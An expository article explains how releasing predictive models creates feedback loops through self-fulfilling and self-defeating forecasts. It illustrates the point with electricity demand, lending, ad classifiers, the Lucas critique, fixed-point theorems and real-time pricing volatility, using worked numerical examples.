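# How a Released Model Creates a Feedback Loop That Its Training Data Never Contained

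## When a prediction reaches the people it describes

A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past records, that uses what is known now to estimate something not yet known. A feedback loop forms when the model's estimates change the thing they estimate or the data used for later estimates. Builders usually fit a model to records of people who had never seen its output, so those records contain no information about how people respond to it. Banks, hospitals, search engines, map services and electricity companies run models whose estimates reach the people concerned, either directly or through someone who acts on them. Economists were arguing about the consequences nearly a century ago.

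A hypothetical electricity company forecasts the next evening's peak demand. Its engineers have ten years of daily records, each listing the temperature, the day of the week, the previous day's demand, and the peak that followed. They look for the rule that best reproduces the recorded peaks from the other three values. The rule is the *model*, the records are its *training data*, the three values are its *inputs* (or features), and the peak is the *outcome*. For two years the forecast goes only to the control room, where operators use it to decide how many power stations to keep ready. Customers never hear of the forecast, so it doesn't affect when they cook dinner.

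Then the company starts sending the forecast to customers' phones, with a request to use less when it is high. Many customers wait until ten o'clock to run their washing machines, and the peak comes in below the forecast. The model hasn't changed, but its forecasts are now too high on the evenings that matter most, when it predicts high demand.

The *release* of a model, also called its deployment, is the moment its output begins to reach users or influence what they receive. Before release, this system was an *open loop*, meaning that its forecasts had no effect on its later inputs. Release made it a *closed loop* by allowing the forecasts to affect those inputs. Both terms come from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems that change over time. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) applies them to machine learning.

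The control room also acted on the forecast, but this left the loop open because its actions changed the supply of power, and the model predicts demand. If the operators had raised the price of electricity whenever the forecast was high, they would have closed the loop without any customer seeing the forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts a related distinction that the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani drew in 1954 between private predictions, which they said have no causal power, and public ones, which can alter the course of events. The demand example suggests that even a secret forecast can change the outcome it predicts if the people who hold it can influence that outcome.

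Releasing a model puts at risk its *validity*, the claim that the fitted relation will hold for new cases. The standard guarantees of machine learning assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Seldin (2026) points out in the textbook *Machine Learning* that they therefore do not apply when an algorithm changes the environment it works in. In his example, past data can predict congestion on a network link, but the predictions stop being right once engineers use them to reroute traffic.

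### From a number to a changed evening

Several steps lie between the forecast and the lower peak, and the loop stays open if any one of them fails. The model outputs a number for tomorrow evening. The company turns that number into a message, which can lose information. For example, a text that goes out only above some threshold doesn't distinguish a fairly high evening from a record one. Some customers read the text and form beliefs about whether the company is right, whether the price will go up, and whether one household makes any difference. Some of them then act. Their combined effect on demand is noticeable only if many households respond, for example by delaying a hundred thousand washing machines. Finally, the meters record the lower peak. The engineers score the forecast against this record, enter it as "previous day's demand" among the model's inputs for the next day, and may later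 refit the model to it.

Machinery can bypass the belief step. A thermostat wired to the forecast cuts the heating without anyone in the house forming an opinion.

How far the peak moves depends on the share of customers whom the message reaches and on what they have at stake. A household that pays the same price all day has little reason to respond. Timing matters too, because people who get the text at noon can plan around it, while those who get it at 5:45, with the oven already on, mostly cannot. It also matters whether everyone acts at once. A demand forecast gives everybody the same number at about the same hour, so their responses coincide, whereas a credit score concerns one applicant. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the older economic debate was about central forecasts of the whole economy, whereas machine learning mostly deals with individual predictions whose effects add up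 across a population. But individual predictions can also lead many people to act at once. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation service that computes a route for each driver separately. When a concert ends and many drivers take the same "fastest" road, the road clogs.

The *gain* can summarise all this for a given system in one number. It is how much the outcome moves when the published prediction moves by one unit. The gain was zero while the forecast stayed in the control room. Theorists use a more general measure called sensitivity, which limits how far the whole distribution of the data can shift for a given change in the model's parameters. The shift is the smallest average distance the data points would have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one. If the sensitivity is zero, the model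 has no influence on its data, as in the textbook setting.

### What the feedback changes

The customers' response is *outcome feedback*, in which the prediction changes the outcome it predicts. In *input feedback*, the prediction changes the data used to make later predictions. A prediction can also create feedback by affecting who has a record in the data.

Pagan and colleagues draw finer distinctions. They reviewed 24 papers and classified feedback loops by which part of the system a prediction-based decision alters. They identify five loops, and a single lender can set off all of them. In an outcome loop, a high predicted risk of default leads the lender to charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In a feature loop, the lender's decision changes what lenders can later observe about the borrower, as when repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score. An applicant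 can also change the score deliberately by opening several credit lines to look safer, without becoming any better at repaying. If the loan changes the borrower's real ability to repay, the loop is an individual one, which counts as both outcome and input feedback because the change may appear in both.

The remaining two loops affect who enters the data. In the "ML model" loop, a lender learns about repayment only from people who got a loan, so its past decisions determine whose records it can train on later. In the sampling loop, people who expect a refusal may stop applying. Pagan and colleagues also describe speech recognition that works badly for non-native speakers. Those speakers give up on the product, the company then collects recordings only from native speakers, and the next version may work even worse for non-native speakers. Such a loop can be hard to notice because the data no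 longer includes the people the product fails.

They simulated a case of this kind: a platform with 1,000 users in two groups of about equal size, one of them less interested in a certain video. Users who did not get the recommendation left, and each newcomer was more likely to come from whichever group was larger then. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 users to 89. The departures and the replacement rule are assumptions, so the simulation shows that the mechanism can work but gives little evidence of how often it does. A loop can also correct an error. In another of their simulations, the platform began by underestimating one group's interest, and clicks on its recommendations gradually corrected the estimate.

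Pagan and colleagues count an effect on the outcome as a loop only if somebody reuses the outcome, for instance to retrain the model. This definition is too narrow for the demand forecast. Under it, a company that published its forecast and never used the resulting peaks would have no loop, yet publication would still change the peak enough to make the forecast wrong. It therefore seems better to define a *feedback channel* as any path by which a model's output changes its later inputs or the outcomes it is judged against. Retraining alone does not create a loop. If a lender could observe everyone's repayment behaviour regardless of its decisions, and those decisions changed nothing else, it could retrain every week without creating a loop.

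### The arrows that release adds

In a causal diagram, an arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B. Before release, the diagram for the demand forecast has arrows from the inputs to the peak, because cold weather makes people turn on heaters, and from the inputs to the forecast, because the model computes the forecast from them. The forecast and the peak rise and fall together because the cold affects both. No arrow runs from the forecast to the peak, since an operator who typed a false forecast into the control-room screen would not have changed demand.

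Release adds the arrow from forecast to peak. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, treat it accordingly as an intervention on the diagram. The inputs now affect the outcome by two routes, directly and by way of the prediction. Write X for the inputs, Y for the outcome and Ŷ for the prediction, and the relation between inputs and outcome becomes

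P(Y | X) = ∫ P(Y | Ŷ, X) P(Ŷ | X) dŶ

The last factor, P(Ŷ | X), is the released model. After release, the relation between temperature and demand depends partly on this model, though the engineers had thought of it as a fact about their customers. If they replace the model, the relation changes even though no customer has changed.

This diagram covers only outcome feedback; Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that predictions don't change the inputs. Input feedback needs a path from today's prediction to tomorrow's inputs. Sometimes that path is a new arrow, as when a search engine promotes a result and so raises the click rate it will use to rate that result the next day. In the demand example, an existing arrow is enough. Yesterday's demand is already an input, so when the forecast changes today's peak, that arrow carries the effect into tomorrow's forecast. Feedback that changes which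 cases enter the data requires another arrow, from the prediction to whether a case is recorded.

### Drift with and without the model's help

Demand changes for reasons unrelated to the forecast, such as a factory closing or households buying heat pumps. Change in the data that would have happened without the model is *ordinary drift*, and change caused by the model's output is *model-caused drift*, or "performative drift" in the literature. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) illustrates the difference with examples from medicine. An ageing population changes a hospital's data whether or not the hospital uses a model. A model that predicts which patients will return after discharge changes the data because its warnings prompt follow-up care, which prevents some of the returns. This changes the relation between a patient's features and the outcome. A triage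 system that alters which patients arrive can instead change the inputs without changing the relation between symptoms and illness.

The two sorts of drift can look identical on a chart of forecast errors, because a closed factory and a successful text message both leave the peak below the forecast. Telling them apart requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if nobody had published the forecast. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) defines feedback as the difference between the prediction a model makes in the next period and the prediction it would have made if nobody had ever published its output. One can make the same comparison for outcomes, but nobody observes both histories for the same evening, so it takes an experiment or fairly strong assumptions.

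A model can go wrong after release in two ways. The frozen demand model is invalid on its first public evening because the engineers fitted it to customers who received no messages, and the company has just started sending messages. Retraining can cause a different problem. If the engineers refit the model to the lowered peaks, the new forecasts are lower, customers see less reason to cut back, and the new model may also be wrong. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this process as an alternation between fitting a model and having its release shift the data again. In that setting, retraining meant to keep a model current may degrade it.

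### A loop that its builders did not open

The electricity company knew when it had released its forecast, but a model's builders do not always know when its predictions have been released. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) describes how a feedback channel could open without the knowledge of the people responsible for a model. The example is hypothetical, but it includes enough engineering detail to follow.

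Suppose a team at Google builds a classifier that estimates the probability that a search query has commercial intent. The team wants it for offline work, such as forecasting the growth of different kinds of query. One of its inputs is the expected cost of a click on an advertisement, because advertisers pay more to reach people who are about to buy something. The team updates the inputs periodically but rarely refits the classifier, because that would take hand-labelled examples and a statistician's time.

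Now the team that serves the advertisements learns about the classifier and decides to fetch more candidate advertisements for queries with a high score. The extra candidates increase competition in the auction, which raises the average click cost. At the next update, the classifier takes in the higher cost and returns a higher score, so the serving system fetches even more advertisements. If a query's score is too low by mistake, the query attracts fewer advertisements and its click cost falls, which makes the low score look correct.

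By the definition above, the release happened on the day the second team connected its system, and the classifier's builders took no part in it. No one in this case reads a prediction and changes their mind about it. The output affects searchers and advertisers through what they receive and through the price. The case also blurs the division between freezing and retraining, because the classifier stays frozen while its errors can grow from one update to the next as its input drifts.

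With only one classifier, the first team might have been able to keep a list of everyone who used its output. But Wager and colleagues, who ran a pilot study on a live predictor in a search engine, argue that nobody can know all the feedback channels in advance in large industrial systems, where networks of classifiers feed one another.

### Names for the phenomenon

The classifier's mistakes tend to confirm themselves, as does the lender's prediction of default, because the high rate helps cause the default. These predictions are *self-fulfilling*. The demand forecast is *self-defeating*, or self-negating, because a high forecast leads people to act in a way that keeps it from coming true. Neither term implies that the effect is good or bad. The company sent its messages to lower the peak, so its forecast is wrong on the evenings when the messages work. "Positive" and "negative" feedback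 are easier to misread. In systems theory they mean that a loop amplifies or dampens a disturbance, but Pagan and colleagues found other authors using them for good and bad results.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that the problem ruled out economic forecasting by theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would change the activity it described. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered in 1954 that under a fairly mild condition there is a *consistent forecast*, one that still comes true after people have responded to it. Perdomo (2025) extends that answer in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proving that accurate prediction is always possible however predictions influence the data, but adds that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. Accuracy alone is therefore of little use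 to a company that wants a low peak.

Machine learning had no theory of these effects until recently. Kehrenberg and colleagues date the field to 2020, when Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt published the paper that made *performative prediction* the research term. "Performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where "I apologise" is a performative utterance because saying it carries out the act. In the 2020 framework, the distribution of the data is a function of the released model, written D(θ) for a model with parameters θ, and both inputs and outcomes can change. In the basic version, the same model always produces the same distribution, however often its owners have released it before. This doesn't describe electricity customers who grow tired of the messages by February, but later researchers have extended the framework to systems whose response depends on their past.

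## Why data from before release cannot show the response

The electricity company has ten years of records from evenings without messages, and a hundred years of such records would reveal no more about how customers respond to one. One equation shows why:

y = a·x + b·s + noise

Here y is the evening's peak demand, x is the temperature (one input is enough for the argument), and s is the message customers receive, on a scale where zero means no message. The coefficient a is the effect of temperature on demand, b is the effect of the message, and the noise is everything else that affects demand.

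Before release, s is zero every evening, so b·s is zero whatever the value of b. Two companies could have identical records even if one's customers would ignore a message and the other's would respond strongly to it. Every value of b fits these records equally well, so no fitting method can determine b from them. Statisticians call such a coefficient *unidentified*. More records reduce the uncertainty about a, but not about b.

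A more flexible model, such as a neural network that can approximate any function f(x, s), doesn't help, because the records constrain the function only where s is zero. Any two functions that agree there fit equally well. The network will still return a number for s = 20, but that number depends on the engineers' choice of architecture and training method, not on how customers would respond. The same problem arises if s is constant but not zero. If the company had sent the same "please save energy" text every evening for ten years, b·s would be a constant, and the fit would absorb it into the intercept.

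Testing a model on held-out data cannot show the response either. Engineers normally set some records aside, fit the model to the rest, and score it on the records they set aside. Seldin compares selecting a model to picking an archer for a competition by a single trial shot, when a poor archer may get lucky. A larger test set is like more trial shots, and it reduces the role of luck. But it cannot show whether releasing the model will change the outcomes it predicts, because every record in the test set was collected before the release.

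After release, s is the forecast itself, which is â·x if â is the engineers' estimate of a. Substituting this into the equation gives

y = (a + b·â)·x + noise

Engineers who look only at evenings after release can estimate the sum a + b·â, but they can't split it, because the message and the weather always vary together. They could subtract the slope from before release and solve for b, but only if the effect of the weather itself hasn't changed since then. It would change if, for example, many people bought heat pumps.

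### One set of records, several correct forecasts

Suppose that on a cold evening demand would peak at 100 units if the company published nothing, and that each unit of published forecast above 80 cuts demand by 0.5. In the equation, a·x is 100, s is the forecast minus 80, and b is −0.5. The model predicts 100, which is correct for an evening without messages. When the company publishes that forecast, customers cut their use by 10, half of the 20 units above 80. Demand then peaks at 90, so the forecast is 10 units too high.

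The consistent forecast F must equal the demand it produces:

F = 100 − 0.5·(F − 80)

Collecting the terms gives 1.5·F = 140, so F is 93.3. This value is 13.3 above 80, and subtracting half of 13.3, or 6.7, from 100 gives 93.3 again. Publishing 95, the midpoint of 90 and 100, would produce a peak of 92.5, so splitting the difference doesn't find the solution. This calculation doesn't show whether repeated updating would lead the company to 93.3. Publishing 93.3 would leave the peak 3.3 units higher than publishing 100 did.

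The calculation used two numbers, 0.5 and 80, that appear nowhere in the ten years of records. Other customers with the same history might not respond to the forecast, or might respond by using more power. For example, they might charge cars and batteries in the early evening because a high forecast makes them expect power cuts. The correct forecast is different in each of these three cases.

| Response to each unit of forecast above 80 | Peak if the company publishes 100 | Peak if it publishes 93.3 | Consistent forecast |
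|---|---|---|---|
| Customers cut demand by 0.5 | 90 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Customers do not respond | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Customers raise demand by 0.5 | 110 | 106.7 | 120 |

If an engineer corrects for a customer response that doesn't exist, a perfect forecast becomes wrong by 6.7. If customers respond in the opposite direction from what the engineer assumed, the correction increases the error from 10 to 13.3. So an engineer who has only the old records can't safely lower the forecast just because they expect some reaction.

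### Observing a prediction and setting one

In probability notation, the old records show P(Y | X), the distribution of the outcome Y given the inputs X when the company publishes no prediction. After release, the company needs P(Y | X, do(Ŷ = ŷ)), the distribution of the outcome given the same inputs when somebody sets the prediction to ŷ and people receive it. The "do" means that the value is set, not merely observed. The two distributions are the same only if the prediction has no effect on the outcome.

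The control room's logs hold two years of forecasts next to the peaks that followed, but they can't show how customers respond to a forecast, because no customer saw those forecasts.

Logs can be misleading even when people acted on the earlier predictions. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, consider a case in which an expert or an older model has already been making yes-or-no predictions, and an analyst compares outcomes after each kind. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prediction, because the predictions were based on the cases themselves. Patients whom a doctor expects to die differ from those the doctor expects to live, and their outcomes would have differed even if the doctor had said nothing. Comparing only cases with identical inputs doesn't help when the predictor is a fixed formula, because identical inputs always produce the same prediction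 and there is no second group to compare.

### When a correct public forecast exists

The consistent forecast of 93.3 came from a straight line chosen for convenience. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper of the same year on election polls, asked whether a consistent forecast must always exist. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, restates their result. If P is the published prediction and p is the value that then occurs, then p = R(P), where R describes how people respond. In Grunberg and Modigliani's case, p is the market price of a commodity, which depends on P because suppliers act on the price they expect. A correct public prediction is a value P* with R(P*) = P*, called a fixed point of R.

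Grunberg and Modigliani, like Simon, proved that such a value exists if R is continuous (a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome) and bounded (the outcome stays within fixed limits). They used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but a graph is enough when the forecast is a single number. In an election, for example, a candidate's share of the vote must lie between 0 and 100 percent. The graph shows the published share on the horizontal axis and the resulting share on the vertical axis, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. At the left edge the forecast is 0, so the result can't be below the diagonal. At the right edge the forecast is 100, so the result can't be above it. An unbroken curve from one edge to the other must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere, whether voters flock to the leader or rally to the underdog, and the forecast at that point is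 correct.

Both conditions matter. Suppose each unit of forecast above 80 raised demand by a full unit. Demand would then always be 20 above the forecast, so a forecast of 100 would lead to demand of 120, and a forecast of 120 to demand of 140. No forecast would be consistent, because this response has no upper limit. Households own a limited number of appliances, so the real curve eventually flattens and meets the diagonal.

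Continuity is harder to take for granted, and strictly speaking it never holds, because voters and households come in whole numbers. Small jumps do little harm, because a forecast placed where the curve jumps across the diagonal misses by no more than the size of the jump, which may be one vote in a million. The error can be large when many people's responses change at the same forecast value. Perdomo points out that institutions often create such thresholds on purpose, as when school counsellors give extra attention to students whose predicted probability falls below a fixed cut-off.

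The theorem shows that a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction, in which nobody hears the forecast. This is true only if the forecaster already knows R. Palacio-Vera observes that the forecaster must then also know how far people will believe the forecast, because each degree of belief produces a different R and so a different P*. Public prediction is therefore harder in practice, because a forecaster can fit a private prediction to old records, but those records contain no values of R for any published forecast.

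Later work also limited the theorem's scope. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a model of a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### Crowded or clear

A yes-or-no forecast has only two values, so people's response to it can easily jump. Suppose a road jams when more than 650 cars use it, and 1,000 drivers might take it. If the radio announces "crowded", most of them stay away, 400 cars come, and the road is clear. If it announces "clear", 900 come and the road jams. Neither announcement can be correct, because drivers respond to each in a way that makes it false.

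Publishing a number instead of a yes-or-no forecast can help. Suppose 900 cars come if the forecast is zero, and one fewer comes for every two cars in the forecast. Then a forecast of 600 brings 600 cars. But this works only if drivers respond in nearly the same way to forecasts of 640 and 660. If they all know that the limit is 650 and only check whether the forecast exceeds it, any forecast up to 650 brings 900 cars and any higher one brings 400. The number then has the same effect as a yes-or-no forecast, and again no forecast matches the number of cars that come.

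The opposite problem arises when people want to do what others do. If a trusted authority predicts a run on a bank, depositors withdraw their money and the run happens. If it predicts calm, they leave their money in the bank. Either forecast would come true, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. Palacio-Vera models the two kinds of crowd as "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. If everyone is a tracker, a public forecast that everyone believes can be correct even when no correct private forecast is possible.

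Perdomo's theorem that accurate prediction is always possible is consistent with the road example, because Perdomo lets the forecaster choose at random between forecasts and requires only that the errors average out. In his example, an event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the forecaster publishes a probability p of 0.5 or less, and with probability p − 0.01 if p is higher. No single p is correct. But the forecaster can toss a coin each day to choose between publishing 0.5, which makes the true probability 0.51, and publishing 0.501, which makes it 0.491. The average forecast and the average probability are then both 0.5005. Every forecast is off by 0.01, but the errors cancel, so an observer who treats 0.5 and 0.501 as practically the same forecast will find almost nothing wrong.

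These forecasts are nearly worthless because they always put the chance at about one half. Their expected squared error is 0.25, the largest any forecast can have in this example. Publishing 0 would make the event happen only 1 percent of the time and reduce the expected squared error to 0.01. A forecaster whose pay depends on squared error would therefore publish 0, which is slightly false, instead of the mixture that is right on average. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an Alignment Forum post, is about this gap. A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities when the forecast can't affect the event. A reader explains in a comment on the post that when the forecast does affect the event, a forecaster can gain points both by being more accurate and by making the outcome easier to predict.

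Perdomo also gives a procedure for finding forecasts that are right on average without knowing the response beforehand. But the procedure works by publishing forecasts and recording what happens after each one. Its guaranteed error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of published forecasts, and records from before release don't count towards that number.

### The same argument about economic policy

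In the 1960s and 1970s economists used large statistical models to advise governments. They fitted equations for consumption, investment and wages to past records, then used them to predict the effects of a proposed policy. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that such predictions could in principle give no useful information about the policy's actual effects. People decide how much to spend, invest and produce partly by what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes their expectations, and therefore the coefficients estimated under the old one. This argument became known as the Lucas critique.

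One of his examples is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of employment and output to be higher when inflation is higher. In Lucas's model, each supplier sees the price of its own product but not the general price level. When all prices rise unexpectedly, suppliers partly mistake the rise for stronger demand for their own goods, and they produce more. Only the surprise matters, so in simplified form

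output = normal output + c·(inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose that people expected 2 percent inflation in every year on record, and that c is 0.5. In a year with 4 percent inflation, output was 1 percent above normal. Because expected inflation never varied, an economist who fits output to inflation finds a steady upward slope, and the term for expectations becomes part of the intercept, as the unchanging text message did. The fitted line implies that keeping inflation at 4 percent would permanently keep output 1 percent above normal. But once the government adopts that policy and people come to expect 4 percent, the surprise is zero and output returns to normal.

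Lucas also showed how large the error can be. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how taxes affect firms' purchases of equipment, assuming that firms regard every tax change as permanent. An investment tax credit, which refunds part of the price of new equipment, is usually a temporary measure against a recession, and a firm that expects it to end next year has a reason to buy now. With a cost of capital of 14 percent and depreciation of 15 percent a year, Lucas calculated that introducing a frequent but always short-lived credit would raise the stock of equipment that firms want about seven times as much as introducing a permanent one. For a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts one year, the ratio was about 4.5. Lucas assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and he expected a more realistic delay to reduce these ratios somewhat. He thought it would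 be difficult, perhaps impossible, to work out what firms had believed about the credit introduced in 1962, because they had never seen one before. Customers who receive their first demand forecast also have no earlier experience of one.

Lucas did not dispute that the models forecast the next few quarters well, but he argued that this success was no evidence about what would happen under a different policy. Likewise, two years of accurate forecasts in the control room are no evidence about what will happen on the first evening the forecasts are public.

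Lucas assumed that people choose what is best for them and that the best choice depends on policy, which gives a reason to expect the coefficients to change when policy does. How much they change is an empirical question on which economists have disagreed. The argument from s = 0 does not require customers to respond rationally, but its conclusion is weaker because b could still be zero, in which case the old model would keep working.

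### When the old model survives

If each unit of forecast above 80 cut demand by only 0.02, publishing 100 would produce a peak of 99.6, and the error would be hard to distinguish from ordinary forecast errors. The old model also remains accurate when nobody who receives the forecast can influence the outcome. A rain forecast changes how many people carry umbrellas, but it doesn't change whether it rains. In the demand example, the model stays correct on every evening when the forecast is 80 or less. If nine evenings in ten are like that, the company could publish forecasts for weeks before it noticed an error.

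Opposite responses can also cancel. If half the customers delay their washing and the other half hurry to finish before the peak price, the total may hardly change. But this depends on who receives the message, so the responses could stop cancelling when the company adds a new district.

The argument also loses its force when the training data already contain comparable messages. Suppose a regional newspaper had printed demand forecasts for years, sometimes too high and sometimes too low for reasons unrelated to the weather. Then s varied partly independently of x, so the engineers can estimate b. If the newspaper had instead printed a warning on every freezing evening and on no other, the engineers could not separate the warning's effect from the frost's. The messages also have to be similar in other ways, because people's response to a line on page seven is weak evidence of how they will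 respond to a text message from the company at five o'clock.

A bank may be in a better position than the electricity company. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that if a bank's risk estimates affect defaults through the interest rate, the bank might deal with the problem by making that rate an input to the model. It can do this because the rate is on record and has varied. The bank still needs data on borrowers of similar risk who paid different rates, and the method doesn't cover borrowers who change their finances to suit the model, because they couldn't do that before the model was released.

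A company cannot tell from records collected before release whether releasing its predictions will change the outcome, so it needs other knowledge. We know from physics that a forecast does not affect whether it rains. For electricity customers, the company has to reason about how they would behave or test some messages on them.

### What a model of behaviour or a pilot adds

A *structural model* describes how people make a decision and estimates their response to the forecast from how they responded to something else in the past. Suppose the company changed its prices several times over the ten years, and its records show that a price rise of 10 percent cuts the peak by 3 units. The engineers then assume that every 10 units of forecast above 80 affect customers as much as a price rise of 10 percent. On this assumption, each unit of forecast above 80 cuts the peak by 0.3 units, and the consistent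 forecast is 95.4. If the true figure is 0.5, publishing 95.4 produces a peak of 92.3, an error of about 3, compared with 10 for the uncorrected forecast.

A rough model of behaviour can therefore be worth having, but it assumes that a text message affects customers in the same way as a price rise. Records from before release show the effect of prices, but they cannot be used to test that assumption. If customers ignore the messages, the same correction creates an error of 4.6 where there was none.

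Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that someone who knows the response well enough to simulate it can train a model through any number of simulated releases without affecting the real world. The model is then fitted to simulated customers, so it is only as good as the simulation. Lucas argued that outsiders can predict people's responses only when both groups understand the rule in force the same way. A company that announces "we will text you whenever the forecast exceeds 80" and keeps to it gives its engineers a better chance of predicting how customers will respond than one that moves the threshold every few weeks.

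A *pilot* replaces the assumption about messages with a measurement. The company might text its forecast to 2,000 randomly chosen households for one winter and compare their use with that of 2,000 others who receive nothing. The pilot is itself a small release, so its data doesn't come from before release. It works because it varies s while both groups have the same weather.

Gower-Winter and Krempl propose doing something similar before a model exists. While collecting the training data, researchers assign each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin toss, then test whether the two groups' outcomes differ. The simplest version assumes that the prediction has the same effect on every kind of case. If it lowered demand in flats and raised it equally in houses, the effects could cancel out and the test would find no difference. Gower-Winter and Krempl also acknowledge that random predictions can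 be costly or unethical. A coin toss could, for example, decide whether a patient receives palliative or curative care. People who learn that their forecast was random also have little reason to believe it, so they may respond differently than they would to a real one.

Anyone using a pilot has to assume that its results carry over to the full release. If the forecast never exceeded 90 during a mild pilot winter, estimating the response to a forecast of 110 means guessing that the relationship stays linear. Households may also respond eagerly in the first month and stop reading the texts by the third.

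The most serious assumption is about scale. A pilot measures what happens when a few people receive the message while everyone else carries on as before. This may be enough for washing machines, if one household's decision to wait barely affects its neighbours. It fails when one person's outcome depends on what other people were shown, which researchers call *interference*. Suppose that ten of the thousand drivers receive the "crowded" message in a pilot. They turn off into an empty side street, save several minutes, and are likely to follow the advice next time. The pilot therefore records only shorter journeys. At full release, hundreds of drivers take the same turning and the side street jams.

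## How strong or late responses destabilise electricity and traffic

When the side street jams, the navigation service reports the jam, drivers go back to the main road, and the main road fills again. Each response changes the next message, which prompts another response. The swings may grow, or they may shrink until traffic settles, depending on the loop's gain and its *delay*, the time between the state a message describes and the moment people respond to that message.

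### A price that changes the demand behind it

Under *real-time pricing*, households pay the wholesale price of electricity as it changes through the day. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) models such a market. A grid operator sets a price for each short interval (five minutes in most regions of the United States) and sends it to consumers. Generators tell the operator what each amount of electricity would cost, but households don't tell it how much they would buy at each price, so it has to predict the next interval's demand. In the simplest version of the model, the operator assumes demand will be the same as in the last interval. Roozbehani and colleagues note that real operators were using variations of this rule.

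Consumers see the current price λ(t) and buy until one more unit would be worth less to them than it costs. Write D(λ) for the amount they buy at price λ. The operator takes this amount as its forecast for the next interval, orders it from the cheapest generators, and sets the new price at the cost of the last unit. That cost is the slope c′ of the total cost curve, so

λ(t+1) = c′(D(λ(t)))

A high price cuts demand, so the operator forecasts low demand and sets a low price. Demand then rises, and the next price is high again.

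The *price elasticity* of demand is the percentage by which demand changes when the price changes by 1 percent, and the price elasticity of supply is the same measure for generators' output. The consumers' elasticity divided by the generators' is the *relative price elasticity*, which is the gain of this loop in percentage terms. Suppose a 1 percent price rise cuts demand by 0.5 percent. If generators supply 1 percent more for each 1 percent rise in price, the cut in demand lowers the next price by 0.5 percent, so the ratio is 0.5. If they supply only 0.25 percent more, the same cut lowers the next price by 2 percent, and the ratio is 2. The ratio can therefore be high even when consumers respond weakly, if extra supply is expensive.

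Roozbehani and colleagues proved that if the ratio stays below 1 at every price, the price converges from any starting point. A linear market shows why 1 is the natural limit. Suppose that

next price = 100 − b × current price

| Interval | Price with b = 0.5 | Price with b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 | 50 |
| 1 | 65 | 40 |
| 2 | 67.5 | 52 |
| 3 | 66.25 | 37.6 |
| 4 | 66.9 | 54.9 |

The consistent price, which reproduces itself, is 66.7 in the market with b = 0.5 and 45.5 in the market with b = 1.2. In each interval the price moves to the other side of this value, and its distance from it is multiplied by b. The distance therefore halves when b is 0.5, and the market settles, but it grows by a fifth when b is 1.2, so even a tiny disturbance eventually becomes a large swing. In a real market the swings would stop growing once every flexible appliance was either on or off, but they could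 continue at that size.

The same arithmetic applies to the electricity company's forecast, where each unit of forecast above 80 cut demand by 0.5. If the company published each evening's peak as its forecast for the next, and the weather stayed the same, its forecasts would run 100, 90, 95, 92.5, 93.75 and approach the consistent value of 93.3. If customers cut demand by 1.2 for each unit instead, the forecasts would move away from the consistent value.

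A ratio below 1 guarantees stability, but a market can be stable even if the ratio exceeds 1 at some prices. In one example in the paper, the ratio rises towards 2 as the price approaches zero, yet the market settles because the ratio is only about 0.86 at the consistent price. Roozbehani and colleagues prove this with a more general measure of elasticity. Their summary that the market becomes unstable once the ratio exceeds 1 is therefore too strong as a general rule.

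Stable markets can still be volatile. The paper's upper bound on volatility is proportional to 1/(1 − ratio), so it is five times as high at a ratio of 0.9 as at 0.5. When the ratio is close to 1, small random changes in demand can cause large price swings that die out slowly.

Roozbehani and colleagues simulated a day of five-minute prices in a market with average demand of about 4 gigawatts, and compared how much the market fluctuated between intervals with and without real-time pricing. Real-time pricing made the fluctuations 51 times as large in one simulation and 2.3 times as large in another. Flexible demand was twice as responsive as supply in both, but demand that ignored the price was only 7.5 percent of its usual size in the more volatile market, compared with 70 percent in the calmer one. The two markets also had different production costs, so the difference in volatility may not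 be due to unresponsive demand alone. A third set of simulations varied the share of unresponsive demand and adjusted flexible demand to keep the total constant, and volatility rose as the unresponsive share fell.

A small pilot would not reveal the problem, because most consumers would not respond, which would keep the gain low. The model leaves out congested power lines and limits on generators, and it assumes that consumers respond fully within five minutes, so the figure of 51 is not a forecast for any real grid.

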